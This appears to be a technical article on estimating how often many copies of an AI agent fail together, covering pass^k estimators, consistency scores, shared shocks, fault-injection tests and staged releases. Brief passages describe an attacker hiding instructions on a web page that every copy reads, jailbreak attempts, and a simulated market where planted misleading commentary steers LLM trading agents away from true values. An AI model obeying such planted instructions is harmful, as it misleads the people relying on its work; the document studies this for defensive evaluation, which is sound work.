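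Lunardi and colleagues observed a related decline in real models. The share of questions a model answered the same way across all wordings fell with each rewording they added, and the order of the rewordings made almost no difference. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluators tried the same number of versions of each question and looked for them in the same way.

Part of the decline can come from chance. Many evaluators run each version once and count a task as a success only if every version succeeds. An agent with θ = 0.9 regardless of wording would pass all ten versions of a task only 35% of the time. Running each version several times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the lowest of several rough estimates tends to be too low.

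The agent with one bad wording in 20 has a true worst-case score of zero. What this means for ten copies depends on how the wording reaches them:

- If each copy draws its own wording, all ten fail about once in 10 trillion tasks.
- If they share a randomly drawn wording, all ten fail on 5% of tasks.
- If someone sends the bad wording to every copy, all ten fail every time.

An agent that fails on one wording in 10,000 would also have a worst-case score of zero. If its copies all received the same randomly chosen wording, they would all fail 500 times less often.

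The worst-case score is the right measure when every copy receives the same input and someone may choose that input to cause harm. An attacker might hide instructions on a web page that all the copies read, and can try many wordings before publishing the most effective one. Even if such wordings are rare in ordinary requests, the copies are not protected. The chance that all m copies fail is the average over tasks of (1 − θ)^m, where θ is the success rate under a task's worst wording. For the task with a success rate of 0.99 in one wording and 0.5 in the other, θ is 0.5, and ten copies all fail with probability of about 0.001.

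The worst case is usually too pessimistic for a template that the company writes itself. The company can estimate that template's θ directly by running it many times before sending it out. If staff write new templates too often to test each one, the formula for a shared random wording is a better guide, provided the tested wordings resemble what staff write.

The worst-case score averages over tasks, so it is still too optimistic when an attacker can choose the task as well as the wording. An agent that succeeds on 99 of 100 tasks in every wording and fails on the other in a single wording has a worst-case score of 99%, but an attacker can make it fail by choosing that task and wording.

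## Estimating joint failure from a limited number of runs

The formulas so far need each task's success rate, θ, which an evaluator never observes. An evaluator who runs each of M tasks n times has only c, the number of successful runs on each task. Ten runs per task are enough to estimate how often ten copies would all fail a shared task. They are much weaker evidence about ten thousand copies, because whether that many all fail depends on differences in θ too small for ten runs to detect.

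### From success counts to pass^k and pass@k

For each task, the evaluator calculates

estimate of θ^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

estimate of (1 − θ)^k = C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where k is at most n. Averaging the success formula over tasks gives pass^k. Averaging the failure formula gives the chance that k copies all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. Each formula is the share of all possible groups of k different runs that consist entirely of successes, or entirely of failures.

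Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and k = 8. Ten runs contain 45 groups of eight, and only one of them has no failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power is simpler but gives a different estimate, 0.8⁸ = 16.8%.

Milletarì and Kundu explain why the shortcut, (c/n)^k, is too high on average. It is equivalent to drawing k runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count several times, whereas k copies make k separate attempts. Because θ^k is convex, an unusually good set of runs also raises the estimate by more than an equally bad set lowers it. The table shows both methods for a task with θ = 0.8, where the true chance of eight successes in a row is 16.8%.

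| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Shortcut | Group formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 43.0% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 16.8% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 5.8% or less | 0% |
| Average over many evaluations | | 28.7% | 16.8% |

The shortcut happens to be right after eight successes because the observed rate equals θ. The group formula is too low after eight successes and too high after nine or ten, but it is unbiased because its errors cancel on average.

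Applying the shortcut to the failure rate also overstates the chance that all copies fail. In contrast, raising the pooled average of all tasks to a power understates both the chance that all copies succeed and the chance that all fail.

An unbiased estimate for a single task can still be very rough, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points in the example. Averaging over 500 such tasks reduces that to 1.3 points, whereas the shortcut stays about 12 points too high however many tasks the evaluator adds. The published pass^20 for GPT-5.4 on Thinkingbox is higher than the share of tasks the model completed in all 20 runs because it uses this shortcut. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, avoids this bias by reporting the share of tasks that an agent passed on all k runs, which is the group formula with n = k.

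Milletarì and Kundu also derive the exact variance of the pass^k estimate for one task:

Σ [C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] (θ^(2k − r) − θ^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k.

The term in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k runs have r runs in common. Replacing θ with 1 − θ gives the variance for pass@k. In practice the evaluator has to use c/n in place of θ, which understates the standard error when every run had the same result. After ten failures in ten runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although θ could easily be 0.1.

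### Consistency scores from five runs

Outcome consistency, the average of (2θ − 1)², has the same kind of bias. If θ = 0.9 on every task, the true score is 0.8² = 0.64. With five runs per task, the observed success rates have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1/5 = 0.018. The expected score exceeds the true score by four times this variance, so it is 0.64 + 0.072 = 0.712.

Converting 0.712 into a failure correlation gives ρ = 1 − 0.288/0.36 = 0.2, even though the true ρ is zero. In general, with n runs per task, independent failures appear to have a correlation of about 1/n. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. The same agent would score about 0.658 with 20 runs per task, and someone might conclude that it had become less consistent.

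If a paper gives the number of runs, n, readers can correct the score by multiplying the gap between it and 1 by n/(n − 1). Here the gap of 0.288 becomes 0.36, which brings the score back to 0.64.

### Estimating ρ

The failure correlation needs the variance of θ across tasks, but the observed success rates vary more than θ does because each one also contains run-to-run noise. The evaluator can estimate that noise and subtract it:

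1. Calculate S², the variance of c/n across tasks, dividing by M − 1.
2. For each task, calculate (c/n)(1 − c/n) × n/(n − 1), and average over tasks to get the run variance, W.
3. Take S² − W/n as the estimate of Var(θ).
4. Divide that by itself plus W to get ρ.

Each task needs at least two runs, because a single run gives no information about W. If the true ρ is close to zero, the estimate can be slightly negative by chance, and Bay and Yearick recommend setting it to zero in that case. Their estimator is equivalent to these four steps.

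Some published intraclass correlations (ICCs) omit the subtraction. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the observed task averages, S², as the variance between tasks. The ICC they report for GPT-4o on GAIA Level 1 falls steadily as they add runs. They correctly attribute the fall to overestimating the variance between tasks when there are few runs. The overestimate is predictable, and a reader can remove it by dividing the ICC by 1 − ICC, subtracting 1/n, and converting the result R back with R/(1 + R).

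| Runs per question | Published ICC | ICC after subtracting run noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.573 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.565 |
| 64 | 0.561 | 0.558 |

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs for a stable ICC on structured tasks. On these questions, two runs with the correction come closer to the final value than eight runs without it. The correction works less well on Level 3, where GPT-4o rarely succeeds and there are only 26 questions. There it lowers the two-run value from 0.428 to 0.20, while the value after 64 runs is 0.30. With 64 runs the correction hardly changes the result, so the study's main results stand.

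Estimates of ρ can be imprecise even with many runs per task. Bay and Yearick analysed 10,000 attempts per problem by a Llama 3 model on school maths and estimated ρ at 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.54. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the problems and recalculating ρ. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of problems.

### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

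Milletarì and Kundu organise an evaluation in three levels: scenarios such as retail or banking, tasks within a scenario, and runs of a task. For one scenario, the variance of the estimated average success rate is

Var(θ)/M + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(nM).

Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs per task reduces only the second. Treating all nM runs as if they came from separate tasks therefore makes the result look more precise than it is.

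They demonstrate this with a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, with each task's success probability θ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average success rate is 0.4825 whether the runs are grouped by task or treated as 400 separate tasks. The correct standard error is 0.073, but treating the runs as separate tasks gives 0.025. The same data then produce a 95% interval of roughly 43–53% instead of 34–63%.

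Repeated runs add less information than new tasks because they share a task, which is also why copies fail together. The average over n runs on each of M tasks has a variance 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as the average over nM separate tasks. The variance of the number of failures among n copies is larger by the same factor than if the copies failed independently.

Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that mistakenly treats all runs as independent. It would put GPT-4o's success rate on GAIA Level 1 within ±1.4 percentage points, but their results table gives ±8.7 points. The wider interval matches one calculated from the variance between tasks, so they apparently didn't use the printed formula for the table.

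The correct standard error also depends on the question. For the success rate on the benchmark's own tasks, it only needs to include the noise between runs, which enough runs can make negligible. A fleet owner usually wants to know the success rate on other tasks of the same kind, so the standard error should also include the variation between tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu report both kinds of error for the Qwen model before and after its extra training. On 104 banking support tasks, its average success rate rose from 0.479 to 0.624, with standard errors of 0.030 and 0.034. They give a standard error of 0.012 for the gain, which is about what run noise alone would produce. That figure is right for those 104 tasks, but the observed success rate rose on 69 of them and fell on 28, so 0.012 understates the uncertainty about the gain on a different set of banking tasks.

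A simple method accounts for both sources of error in the estimated chance of a joint failure. The evaluator applies the group formula to each task, takes the standard deviation of the results across tasks and divides it by √M. For 20 copies of GPT-5.4 on Thinkingbox, the estimate of 8.9% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 6% to 11%. This method assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work that copies will share, and more runs won't correct the estimate if they aren't.

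### When to add tasks and when to add runs

With a fixed number of runs, the best way to divide them between tasks and repeats depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For average success, it is best to use as many tasks as possible. The total number of runs fixes the run-noise term, so spreading the runs over more tasks reduces only the between-task term. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the variance between tasks is five times the run variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. With ρ = 0.3, it would still be 61% lower.

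Bay and Yearick recommend running each task about 1/ρ times before adding more tasks, where ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. Repeated runs on one task give no more information about an average than single runs on 1/ρ separate tasks, or about three tasks when ρ = 0.3. Their rule makes sense when good tasks are scarce. If new tasks are easy to create, running each one once gives a better estimate of the average, but ρ can't be estimated from one run per task.

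To estimate how often k copies all fail, the evaluator needs at least k runs per task. Beyond that, adding tasks often improves the estimate more than adding runs per task. For example, the blind-spot agent fails every run on one task in 31. If the evaluator uses 1,000 runs to estimate how often five copies of this agent all fail, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points with 200 tasks and five runs each, compared with 2.5 points with 50 tasks and 20 runs each.

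A larger fleet changes this advice, because five failures in a row don't show that a task is hopeless. A task with θ = 0.2 fails five times in a row 33% of the time. The evaluator has to rerun the tasks that failed all five times to find out which are hopeless, while further runs of easy tasks would be wasted.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, propose giving each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, and breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest runs. They also derive the ideal allocation for a simple estimator of pass@k when θ is known, which gives the most runs to tasks with θ near 1/(2k), or about 0.0005 for 1,000 copies. The fewest-successes rule worked well on artificial data with many easy tasks and a few very hard ones, but they could not isolate its benefit on real data. The group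 formulas assume that the evaluator chose n in advance, so it is safest to apply them only to an initial round in which every task gets the same number of runs.

### From ten runs to ten thousand copies

An agent that fails a task in all n runs may still have a success probability θ above zero. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − θ)^n, which stays above 5% as long as θ is below about 3/n. For ten runs, the exact limit is 0.26. Ten failures in ten runs are therefore compatible with all 10,000 copies failing the task, but also with about 2,600 of them succeeding.

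The chance that 10,000 copies all fail a task exceeds 5% only if θ, the probability that a single run succeeds, is below about 0.0003. Ten runs can't distinguish such a task from one with θ = 0.01, on which the agent would also fail ten times in a row 90% of the time. But at θ = 0.01, about 100 of the 10,000 copies would succeed, so they would practically never all fail.

Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. With two runs per task, the expected numbers of tasks with zero, one and two successes depend only on the average of θ and the average of θ². The weak-spot, spread and blind-spot agents have the same s and ρ, so even a million tasks would give the same results for all three, apart from random variation, although their chances of a joint failure are very different.

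*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that the counts from n runs per task determine only the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^n. For more than n copies, the counts are normally consistent with a range of joint-failure rates. In one of the paper's examples, two distributions of θ produce identical counts, but the chance of joint failure among k copies falls exponentially with k for one and much more slowly, as a power of k, for the other.

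The paper also measures how wide the range is in practice, using public records with 10,000 attempts per problem. It calculates the highest and lowest probabilities of 1,000 attempts all failing that are consistent with the counts from 16 runs. In four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest value was between 1.5 times and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 runs, the range sometimes narrowed almost to a single value. In a test on artificial data, neither the number of hard tasks nor their spread was enough to predict the width, so an evaluator has to calculate the range for each set of results.

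Ten runs are more useful for estimating how often most copies fail. In a large fleet, most copies fail a task when θ is below 0.5. If θ is above 0.5, the agent would fail all ten runs less than once in 1,000 times. Ten runs are less reliable when θ is near 0.5. At θ = 0.6, for example, most copies succeed, but the agent succeeds in four or fewer of ten runs 17% of the time.

### Fitting a curve to the success rates

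Many researchers fill the gap by assuming a shape for the distribution of θ, usually a beta distribution like the spread agent's. If θ follows a beta distribution and runs are independent, the counts follow a beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator finds the values of α and β that make the observed counts most likely, then uses them to calculate the chance that m copies all fail, for any m.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted such a model to language models' results on maths and coding tasks and found that α, the exponent of the decline in large fleets, was about 0.35. With that exponent, doubling the number of copies reduces the chance of a joint failure by only about a fifth.

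Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain such slow declines in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any single task with θ above zero, the chance that all copies fail falls exponentially with the number of copies. But as copies are added, the remaining joint failures come from harder and harder tasks. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average chance of joint failure across tasks declines as m^(−b) if and only if the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b − 1). For a beta distribution, b equals α.

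Not every set of tasks has this shape near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer a harmful request, and counted each working attack as a success. One Llama 3 model answered every harmful request within the available attempts. Because no requests were near θ = 0, the chance that all attempts fail fell faster than any power law as attempts increased.

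They acknowledge that n runs can't measure a success rate below 1/n. They count the tasks whose success rates seem to be that low and choose a curve with the same share of tasks in that range. The data therefore show roughly how many tasks have rates below 1/n, but how those rates are spread between zero and 1/n depends on the assumed curve. In a fleet of many more than n copies, that spread determines how often all the copies fail.

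Kazdan and colleagues provide the best evidence that these fits can work. They predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from at most 10,000 attempts in total, spread over 100 to 200 problems, then compared the predictions with records of 10,000 attempts on each problem. Their beta-binomial fit came closest to the true values across the models and datasets they tested. The common alternative, drawing a straight line through pass@k on logarithmic axes, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. It also treats pass@k at different values of k as separate observations, although they all come from the same runs.

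Three features of this test limit what it implies for fleets. It measures squared error in pass@k, so a prediction of 99.9% when the true value is 99% counts as almost perfect, even though it makes a joint failure look ten times rarer. The records can't test success rates below 0.0001. The mathematical justification for the method also assumes that θ is above zero on every task.

The last assumption is the most serious for a fleet owner. A beta distribution contains no tasks with θ exactly zero, so the predicted chance that every copy fails falls towards zero as the fleet grows. If an agent can never do some tasks, the true chance levels off at the share of tasks it can never do. For the blind-spot agent, a beta distribution with the correct average and ρ predicts that 10,000 copies all fail on about one shared task in 820 million, while the true figure is one in 31.

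Comparing the fitted beta distribution with the data would catch this error. For 500 tasks with ten runs each, the distribution predicts about one task with no successes, while the blind-spot agent would have about 16 such tasks. But a fit that passes this check could still be wrong for a larger fleet, because very different distributions can produce the same counts.

Levi adds a maximum that pass@k can never exceed, to account for tasks the agent can never solve. This is better in principle, but a few runs per task can't show whether the maximum is 100% or somewhat less. Levi also shows that a different model, in which repeated attempts depend on one another, fits the same curves about equally well. A good fit is therefore not evidence that differences in difficulty cause the joint failures. To get that evidence, an evaluator needs repeated sessions like those in which Bay and Yearick found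 almost no dependence between attempts.

### Reporting bounds beside the fitted value

A fitted value depends heavily on the assumed curve, so an evaluator should publish it alongside the highest and lowest values that fit the data. For example, a beta distribution with α = 0.105 and β = 0.075 matches GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on Thinkingbox, the share of tasks it completed in all 20 runs, and the share it failed in all 20, each to within about 0.3 percentage points. Under this distribution, 1,000 copies would all fail on 19% of shared tasks, and 10,000 copies would all fail on 15%.

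The upper bound requires no curve. Copies in a larger fleet can't all fail together more often than 20 copies do, so the bound is the 29% of tasks that Astra failed in all 20 runs, or about 33% after allowing for the limited number of tasks. Astra's joint failure rate in a larger fleet would be 29% if θ were exactly zero on all 147 of those tasks.

If θ were 0.002 on those tasks, each would still have a 96% chance of 20 failures in a row, and the published figures would look much the same. Yet all 10,000 copies would fail on such a task together only about once in 500 million attempts. The lower bound from the published figures is therefore practically zero. A fair report for 10,000 copies would give a fitted value of 15%, with bounds of 0% and 29%.

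How much this uncertainty matters depends on the event. With θ = 0.002, about 9,980 of the 10,000 copies fail, and with θ = 0 all of them do. If each copy serves a different customer, the two cases are about equally bad, and the owner already knows enough not to assign the agent these tasks.

The difference matters if a single correct result is enough and someone can recognise it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success on a task with θ = 0.002, the evaluator would need about 1,500 runs. All 147 tasks would need about 220,000 runs, compared with about 10,000 for Astra's entire test on the benchmark.

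## Testing for shocks that hit every copy at once

More runs give a better estimate of how often an agent succeeds, but only under the conditions tested. Evaluators usually run a benchmark with one version of the model and with working tools. A fleet in daily use goes through updates, outages and bad data, any of which can affect every copy at once. To find out how the fleet performs during these events, an evaluator has to test while they are happening or create them.

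### Success that depends on a shared state

Let Z be the state of everything the copies share at a given moment, such as the model version, the date, whether their tools work and whether the data they read is correct. The success rate θ(x, z) now depends on both the task x and the state z. Its average over the tasks that copies receive in state z is s(z).

Suppose two copies work on tasks x₁ and x₂ in the same state Z. Given the tasks and the state, their runs are independent. The law of total covariance then splits the covariance of their outcomes into two parts:

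Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Cov(θ(x₁, Z), θ(x₂, Z) | Z)] + Var(s(Z)).

The first part is the covariance from shared tasks, averaged over states. The second part is the variance of the average success rate across states, which remains even when the copies share no tasks.

A benchmark run in a single state z₀ can be used to estimate s(z₀) and how much θ varies between tasks in that state, but not Var(s(Z)), because estimating a variance requires more than one value. A pass@k or an intraclass correlation from such a run therefore reflects only the variation between tasks in that state. Bay and Yearick's finding that attempts at a fixed problem are almost independent has a similar limit, since their five sessions sampled at most a handful of states.

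### One bad day in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 copies each do one separate job a day. On a normal day, each copy fails with probability 1%. On one day in a thousand, a shock such as a faulty update raises that probability to 90%. The average failure rate is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 90% = 1.09%,

so the shock adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The copies share no tasks, which leaves only the second part of the covariance:

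Var(s(Z)) = 0.001 × 0.999 × (0.90 − 0.01)² = 0.00079.

Dividing this by the variance of a single outcome, 0.0109 × 0.9891 = 0.0108, gives a failure correlation of about 0.07.

On a normal day, about ten of the 1,000 copies fail. On one day in a thousand, about 900 fail together. All 1,000 practically never fail together, because each copy has a 10% chance of success even on the bad day. An owner who watched only for the failure of the whole fleet would miss the problem.

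A benchmark run on a normal day gives a success rate of 99%, which is correct for that day and very close to the long-run average of 98.91%.

### How many days of testing are enough

If a shock has a 0.1% chance of occurring on any day, an evaluator who tests on 30 days has about a 3% chance of encountering it (1 − 0.999³⁰). Running the suite 10,000 times on each of those days would not raise that chance, because all runs on one day share the same state. The evaluator would need to test on more days, just as covering more tasks requires adding tasks rather than repeating runs.

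If an evaluator sees no shocks in 30 days of testing, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that shocks occur on fewer than about one day in ten. Lowering that limit to one day in a thousand takes about 3,000 shock-free days, or more than eight years of daily tests, because shocks that occur on one day in a thousand would still have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing in that time.

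These figures assume that a shock on one day doesn't change the chance of a shock on the next. If each shock instead lasts ten days, and shocks still affect one day in a thousand, a new one begins only about once in 10,000 days. Thirty consecutive test days would have only a 0.4% chance of overlapping with one. Spacing the test days more than ten days apart brings the chance back to about 3%.

Recognising a shock is much easier than happening to test on a day when one occurs. With five runs a day, at least three fail on 99% of shock days, but on only about one normal day in 100,000. An evaluator with a fixed number of runs should therefore spread them over as many days as possible.

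### Repeating the suite on different days

A shock that lowers success by a few percentage points is harder to recognise, because daily scores also vary by chance. The evaluator can calculate the variance of the daily averages and subtract the variance expected from run-to-run noise, as in the estimate of ρ. For example, if an agent with s = 0.9 and ρ = 0.3 on shared tasks runs a 500-task suite once a day, noise alone gives the daily average a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so only variation beyond that is evidence of a changing state.

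*GardenBench* (2026) tested a range of models on the same tasks every day from 17 to 31 August 2026. Every model's accuracy fluctuated slightly, and the two DeepSeek V4 models fluctuated most. No model consistently rose or fell, but the fluctuations changed the daily ranking. That is a good reason to test on more than one day, but it doesn't prove that the models experienced shared shocks, because noise alone can reorder models with similar scores.

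*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) provides clearer evidence of a shock. It tracked several GPT models on one set of tasks for 18 months. The models predicted the band gap of materials, an energy that affects how well a material conducts electricity. In November 2024, an undocumented change to one model's service shifted its typical error by nearly half an electronvolt within a day. The models are old, but the same thing can happen to any fleet whose provider can change the model without notice. The study recommends publishing the exact model version and test dates with every result.

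An agent's performance may also vary with the time of day. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) found that one model's performance on a physics task followed a daily and weekly pattern. The paper suggests that the provider may use less computation when demand is high, but it doesn't establish the cause. It used only ten queries at each time point, so individual measurements are noisy. If the pattern is real, an evaluator who always tests at night could overestimate how well the agent works at midday, when most copies may be busy. The study recommends evenly spaced tests at least once a day and ideally every hour.

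Other tests have found little change between days. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. The agent responded faster at the weekend, but its average results stayed fairly stable. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the paper describes as normal fluctuation. This is reassuring about ordinary days, but a five-day test has only a 0.5% chance of including a shock that happens one day in a thousand.

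### Testing an update before every copy receives it

Some shocks come from the company's own changes, such as new instructions or a new version of a tool. The company doesn't need to know how often such changes go wrong if it can test each one before release. The evaluator runs the suite on the old and new versions and looks for tasks that fail only on the new one. With a normal failure rate of 1%, some tasks will fail by chance, so the evaluator should rerun each failed task.

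A suite of 100 tasks would expose a change that makes nearly every task fail. If the change breaks 3% of tasks, the suite has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it breaks 1%, the chance falls to 63%. Passing the suite therefore makes widespread failure across the fleet unlikely, but a large fleet could still have dozens of new failures a day.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend building such tests into the release process, with automatic alerts when reliability changes by more than chance would explain. They recommend testing every prompt change, however small.

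A staged release limits the damage from problems that tests miss. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a fleet of coding agents that all depend on the same model and software packages. A bad model update or a poisoned package could impair every agent at once, so they recommend releasing changes to part of the fleet first. If each of 1,000 copies does one job a day and 50 of them receive an update that makes 90% of jobs fail, about 45 jobs fail on the first day, instead of the roughly 900 that would fail if every copy received it. As with trying a new kind of request on one copy first, someone has to notice the failures before the update reaches the other copies, and the first 50 could still do something irreversible.

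### Imposing one fault on every run

An evaluator can easily create an outage in a test environment instead of waiting a long time for one. The evaluator switches off a tool, or replaces its data with false data, and runs the whole suite in that state. This measures s(z) for a state z that ordinary test days would almost never include.

The test doesn't measure how often the fault occurs, so the evaluator needs that frequency from another source, such as a supplier's outage records. The fault's contribution to average failure is its frequency times the failure rate under the fault. Its contribution to simultaneous failure is its frequency times the probability that the chosen fleet event happens under the fault. If a large fleet works on separate tasks, that probability is close to 1 when the failure rate under the fault is above the owner's threshold and close to 0 when it is below.

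The table applies this to three hypothetical faults in a shop with 1,000 copies. They never occur at the same time.

| Fault shared by all copies | Share of time | Failure rate under the fault | Share of all jobs that fail this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database is slow | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Order database is down | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Every price is wrong | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% |

Each of the three faults makes more than 20% of the copies fail, so this happens 1.11% of the time. More than half fail when the database is down or the prices are wrong, which happens 0.11% of the time. All 1,000 fail only when the prices are wrong. The slow database causes three quarters of the failures in the table but never makes more than half of the copies fail.

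If copies also share tasks, the evaluator needs a histogram of θ from the runs with the fault, not just the average failure rate in those runs, because some tasks may not use the faulty tool.

The total is a minimum, because it leaves out every fault that nobody thought to test. The frequencies may also be little more than guesses. A record of outages can show that a database is down for about nine hours a year, but few companies will have comparable records for poisoned data. Nagaraj and Lee consider the probability of a common shock the hardest number in their model to estimate, because a company may have seen only one fleet-wide event or none. They recommend trying a range of values and checking how much the result changes. Even if the frequency is unknown, it helps an owner to know that about 900 of the 1,000 copies would fail if the database went down.

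### Why separate faults don't measure joint failure

Some published robustness scores come from tests that inject faults, but the faults may differ from run to run. In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them, and cap the result at 1. A program intercepts the agent's tool calls and injects a fault into each with probability 0.2. Of these faults, 30% are timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate-limit errors and 15% network failures. The rest return incomplete, malformed or empty data.

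Most of these faults never reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, the program retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent receives a faulty result on 0.2 × 0.105, or 2.1%, of its calls. If a task takes ten calls, 19% of runs contain at least one faulty result, so an agent that gave up on all of those runs would still score 0.81.

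Most models scored close to the maximum, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the models handle technical failures gracefully. The scores may be high partly because the test was mild. The researchers acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the changes agents face in practice.

Fleet owners face another problem because the program draws each fault separately, so a fault in one run is no more likely when another run has one. If 1,000 copies each made ten calls under these conditions, about 190 would receive at least one faulty result, and the number would rarely be above 215 or below 165. If the tools instead worked perfectly 97.9% of the time and were down for every copy the other 2.1%, the average share of failed calls would be the same, but at any given time either no copy would be affected or all 1,000 would be.

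An agent's response to scattered faults also doesn't show how it would handle an outage. After a scattered fault, the agent can call the tool again, and the second call works 97.9% of the time. During an outage, the second call fails too, so the agent has to find another way to do the job or tell the customer to come back later. The Princeton score therefore measures tolerance of isolated faults. The same caution applies to ReliabilityBench and other tests with faulty tools if each run has its own faults.

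Evaluators could adapt the Princeton program to measure joint failure. They would choose one tool and one type of fault at the start, apply that fault to every call to the tool in every run, and switch off automatic recovery. Repeating this for every pair of tool and fault type would give a failure rate for each shared state.

Another score from the Princeton study, robustness to a changed environment, is closer to what a fleet owner needs. Rabanser and colleagues rename data fields, change date and time formats and rearrange the tools' responses throughout the benchmark, much as a supplier's new interface would affect every copy at once. Most models again kept nearly all of their accuracy, but the agents also received updated descriptions of the tools. Copies with outdated descriptions could do much worse, because they would keep using the old names.

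### A loss that a larger fleet can't average out

Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically why adding copies doesn't protect a fleet from a common shock. In their model, the harm from copy i is

Lᵢ = aᵢMB + ξᵢ.

B is 1 if the shock happens, with probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the shock, and aᵢ is copy i's exposure to it, which averages 1 across the fleet. ξᵢ is the harm that copy i causes independently of the others, with mean μ. As the fleet grows, the average of the independent harms approaches μ, but the shock term doesn't shrink.

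They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst share 1 − τ of cases. If p is no larger than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall per copy approaches

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

as the fleet grows. The ordinary average is only Mp + μ.

Their example uses M = 1, p = 0.03, μ = 0.15 and τ = 0.95, so the average harm per copy is 0.18. In a large fleet, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 3% with a shock, where harm is 1.15, and another 2% without one, where it is 0.15. The expected shortfall is the average over those cases, 0.75, and a simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without shocks, the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

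The result follows almost directly from assuming that a shock of fixed size reaches the whole fleet. It is a good reason not to treat fleet size as protection, but it isn't evidence about how large or frequent real shocks are.

The floor also depends heavily on the size of the tail. For the fleet with one bad day in a thousand, the failure rate averages only 2.8% over the worst 5% of days, because nearly all of those days are normal. Over the worst 0.1% of days, it averages 90%. An owner worried about rare shocks should choose a tail no larger than the shock's likely frequency.

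The theorem assumes that copies don't react to one another. In an extension, each copy adds a fraction of the other copies' average harm to its own. A fraction of 0.6 raises the floor from 0.75 to 1.875, a factor of 2.5.

A second extension removes the shared model and tools. Each agent adds to its own harm 10% of the others' average harm in normal conditions and 60% under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. The average harm is 0.173, but the expected shortfall stays at 0.292 however large the fleet is. Stress acts as a common shock because it changes how all the agents react to one another. The extension assumes that agents follow one another more closely under stress. Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture and suggest experiments to test it.

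### Misleading news in a simulated market

A simulated trading experiment comes closer to a joint-fault test. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied many language-model agents trading the same asset. They first gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, averaged each model's decisions over five attempts, and removed the part explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. They then measured how strongly what remained was correlated across models.

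The remaining part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over more and more models with the same correlation would reduce this only to 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5. More capable models had more strongly correlated decisions, but correlations between models from the same provider did not differ significantly from those between other pairs. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

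Correlated decisions aren't necessarily correlated errors. The scenarios also varied in recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining part can include well-reasoned responses. Every model received the same scenarios, so this measurement also belongs to the shared-task part of the covariance and doesn't show what happens when shared conditions change.

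The market simulation includes shocks that hit every copy at once. It had one asset, a market maker, language-model agents and "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 about a third of the way through the 100 rounds and fell to 90 about two thirds of the way through. All the agents in a simulation used the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini 2.0 model. The researchers ran each set-up five times with different random numbers.

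When the agents had accurate information, the average distance between the price and the true value fell steadily as they replaced noise traders. When all the traders were agents, the average distance was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. The agents' similarity helped because they all tended to buy when the asset was too cheap and sell when it was too expensive.

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary each round. In the neutral condition, the commentary was generic and had no consistent direction. In the misleading condition, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to use a lower one. The researchers varied the share of agents from none to all in steps of 20%, with three repetitions each.

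Under neutral commentary, every order from the agents moved the price towards the true value. Under misleading commentary, 68% of the Gemini agents' orders did, as did 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. The more agents there were, the further the price moved from the true value. When all the traders were agents, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. A test without the misleading commentary would have supported using as many agents as possible.

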